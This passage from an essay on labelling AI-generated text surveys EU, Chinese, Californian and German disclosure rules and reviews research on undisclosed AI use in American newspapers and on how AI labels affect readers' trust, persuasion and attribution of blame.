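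About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the section for providers. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, Getty Images and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Few of Europe's large newspapers signed, perhaps because the code offers them little they do not already have. The code also includes an EU icon that deployers can choose to use as a label.

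### What other laws make visible

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require services that generate text to add a visible notice that it is AI-generated in many cases, such as when they imitate a person's writing or conversation. The services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code. Social networks have to check for this label and warn users about content that carries it or that seems to be AI-generated. A user may ask for output without the visible notice but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log, including the user's details, for at least six months. Someone accused in an unlabelled text could not use that log to find the person behind it, but an official could, so a whistleblower could not count on remaining anonymous.

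California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law and does not have to say who runs it. Like Utah's rule, it would not have helped Shambaugh.

Germany has an older kind of rule that identifies who is responsible for content, whether or not AI was used to produce it. Its media treaty requires journalistic websites to publish the name and address of a person responsible for the content. This person must live in Germany, have full legal capacity and be fully open to criminal prosecution, which rules out a model. The name does not prove that anyone read a given article before it appeared, but it does tell people with a complaint where to send it.

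### How often newspapers disclose

American newspapers have no equivalent of Article 50 and seldom tell readers that a model helped write an article. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They ran each through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in only seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it.

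These figures depend on how often Pangram mistakes human writing for a model's. The company reports an error rate of 0.001% on news articles, while an outside study found 0.08%. Two of the paper's authors work at Pangram Labs, so the outside figure deserves more weight. Russell and colleagues also tested the program on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. The meaning of the flags is less certain. A second detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" verdicts in a test sample but only 78.4% of its "AI" verdicts, and neither program can show whether a reporter used a model to draft a passage or to tidy it.

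The Media and Journalism Research Center, which is studying how European newsrooms apply Article 50, refuses to use AI detectors and writes that a study resting on them "would deserve to be ignored". That seems too harsh for an estimate across 186,000 articles, but it is a sensible warning against accusing a particular reporter, which Russell and colleagues also decline to do. The Center is instead comparing what outlets publish about their use of AI with what newsrooms say they do. It is starting in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and planned its first report for November 2026. The comparison will show how open outlets are about how they use AI, but not how much AI-written text goes unlabelled.

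Some of the flagged articles are first-person statements. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025, compared with 0.71% of other articles. Many of the writers were guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Readers might want to know that a model was involved, but they know whose position they are reading. A senator who signs an article has adopted it, whether an aide or a model drafted it. At the *Argonaut*, another newspaper in the sample, every article Pangram examined was AI-generated. The bylines implied that someone could answer for the articles, but the reporters seem to have been invented, and the researchers could find no trace of any staff.

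Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one invented or unsupported claim, such as a made-up quotation or wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-generated group and five of the human-written group. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as subject or size of newsroom. But the articles flagged as AI-generated were often published without an editor checking the facts, and in Europe an article published without such a check would need a label.

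### What labels do to trust and persuasion

Newspapers have a plausible reason not to disclose their use of AI. Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI had written it, though 76% said it was important to know whether a text was AI-generated.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) measured this penalty in *The Transparency Dilemma*, which reports 13 experiments. Participants typically rated their trust in someone after reading about that person's work, such as a professor grading papers or a designer producing graphics. Some participants also read that the person had disclosed using AI. Disclosure lowered trust by about 16% for the professor, 18% for an investment firm that had used AI in its advertising and 20% for the designer. Softening the wording of the disclosure did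 not remove the effect. Trust fell less among people who liked technology, but it still fell. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss mainly to a feeling that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

The best-designed test did not find that labels make readers more careful, a benefit that might have justified them despite this drawback. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message supporting the policy, written by GPT-4o. A third of the participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and a third were told nothing about its source. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.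 The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label and by about 1 point compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label also did not affect how accurate people thought the message was. Only older participants reacted differently, moving about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

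The study was large enough to detect a difference of about three points, so it could have missed a smaller one. A limitation that matters more for false statements is that the researchers corrected factual errors in the messages before showing them to anyone, so the experiment could not test whether a label helps people resist an untrue claim. The phrase "expert AI model" also sounds more reliable than the bare notice that most publishers would print.

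Other experiments have found that labels do affect readers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written. In a third, people judged the source of advice less competent when told it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, though its effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants distrusted these headlines because they assumed that a model had written them without human supervision.

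On balance, an AI label seems to hurt the discloser's reputation more reliably than it protects readers. The Munich judges also gave little weight to Google's AI heading.

### People who sign, and people who get the blame

People were reluctant to credit a model even when little was at stake. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues had participants produce postcards with the help of a language model, in two studies with 30 and 96 people. Most did not feel the text was theirs, but they still tended not to name the AI as its author. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt they owned it. They were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed was human.

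Those models were far weaker than today's, and little was at stake in writing a postcard, but the reluctance has also shown up in later work. Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz (2025) asked 155 office workers how much credit various contributions to a text deserved. They gave an AI less credit than a human colleague for the same contribution, even though they thought it important to disclose the AI's involvement. Someone who thinks this way may favour disclosure and still decide that the model's part in a given text was too small to mention.

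There is less research on blame. In an experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020), people held conversations through a messaging app, some with AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants blamed the AI for part of the failure and held the other person less responsible. This suggests that disclosure could benefit a careless publisher by shifting some of the blame to the AI, though the publisher might also lose some trust.

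Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) found little sign of that. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for a helpful or harmful text, written with or without a language model. British participants blamed the person more for a harmful text when it was written with a model. Perhaps people excuse a partner in a conversation that software has steered, but not someone who chose to use a model and released the result. Neither experiment tested how readers would divide the blame for a published falsehood among the developer, the deployer and the user. When Ars Technica printed invented quotations, its readers blamed the site and its reporter, but Ars had already admitted the mistake.

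### Whether a duty to disclose removes the penalty

If disclosure reduces trust and silence is seldom discovered, a publisher has a good reason to stay silent. Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by someone else damages trust more than disclosing does. Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper would lose 16 points of trust by disclosing and 40 by being exposed. It would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 40%. At a 5% chance, it would lose only two points on average by staying silent. An editor with a conscience may disclose anyway, but less scrupulous competitors will do better. Voluntary norms are likely to fail under these conditions, and they seem to have failed at least in American newspapers, where only seven of 200 flagged articles included a disclosure.

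The usual reply is that disclosure carries a penalty only because it is rare. If ten newspapers use models and only one admits it, that one looks worse than the rest, but if the law makes all ten admit it, readers have no reason to prefer one of them over another. The penalty would then fall on using AI rather than on being honest about it. A newspaper that uses no AI would still have an advantage, which seems fair if its readers care about the difference.

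Schilke and Reimann tested part of this reply. In one of their experiments, some participants learned that the disclosure was mandatory and others that it was voluntary. Trust fell in both cases, so a mandate apparently does not prevent the loss of trust. But the participants were still comparing someone who disclosed with someone who did not, and such notices are uncommon. The experiment could not test what happens when every competitor carries the same label and readers have had years to get used to it. Article 50 has been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to find out.

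A duty to disclose also changes little if people ignore it, as He and Bu found with journals' policies. The machine-readable marks that providers must now add could make failing to disclose riskier, because a regulator or a rival could check for them. But a mark in text may not survive copying or rewriting, and the Act requires the marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

Under Article 50, a publisher can avoid the label by reviewing the text. A publisher that fears the label can therefore exaggerate its review instead of hiding its use of a model, and the exaggeration is just as hard to detect. If publishers use the exemption honestly, the label will appear mostly on text that nobody has checked. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments already assumed the label meant this, and they would then be right to be wary of it. Their wariness would be unfair, however, to a publisher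 that reviewed its articles carefully and labelled them anyway.

Such a publisher might be able to reduce the penalty by telling readers more. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2025) showed Americans real AI-generated news articles, with and without a label. Readers trusted the labelled articles less, though they did not rate them as less accurate or fair. The loss largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources the model had used. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that rewording the disclosure made little difference. A list of sources may work better because it gives readers something they can check. It might also help the publisher catch false claims. To list a source for the claim about the haulage firm, the website's publisher would have had to look for the fine in the regulator's register, and would have found none.
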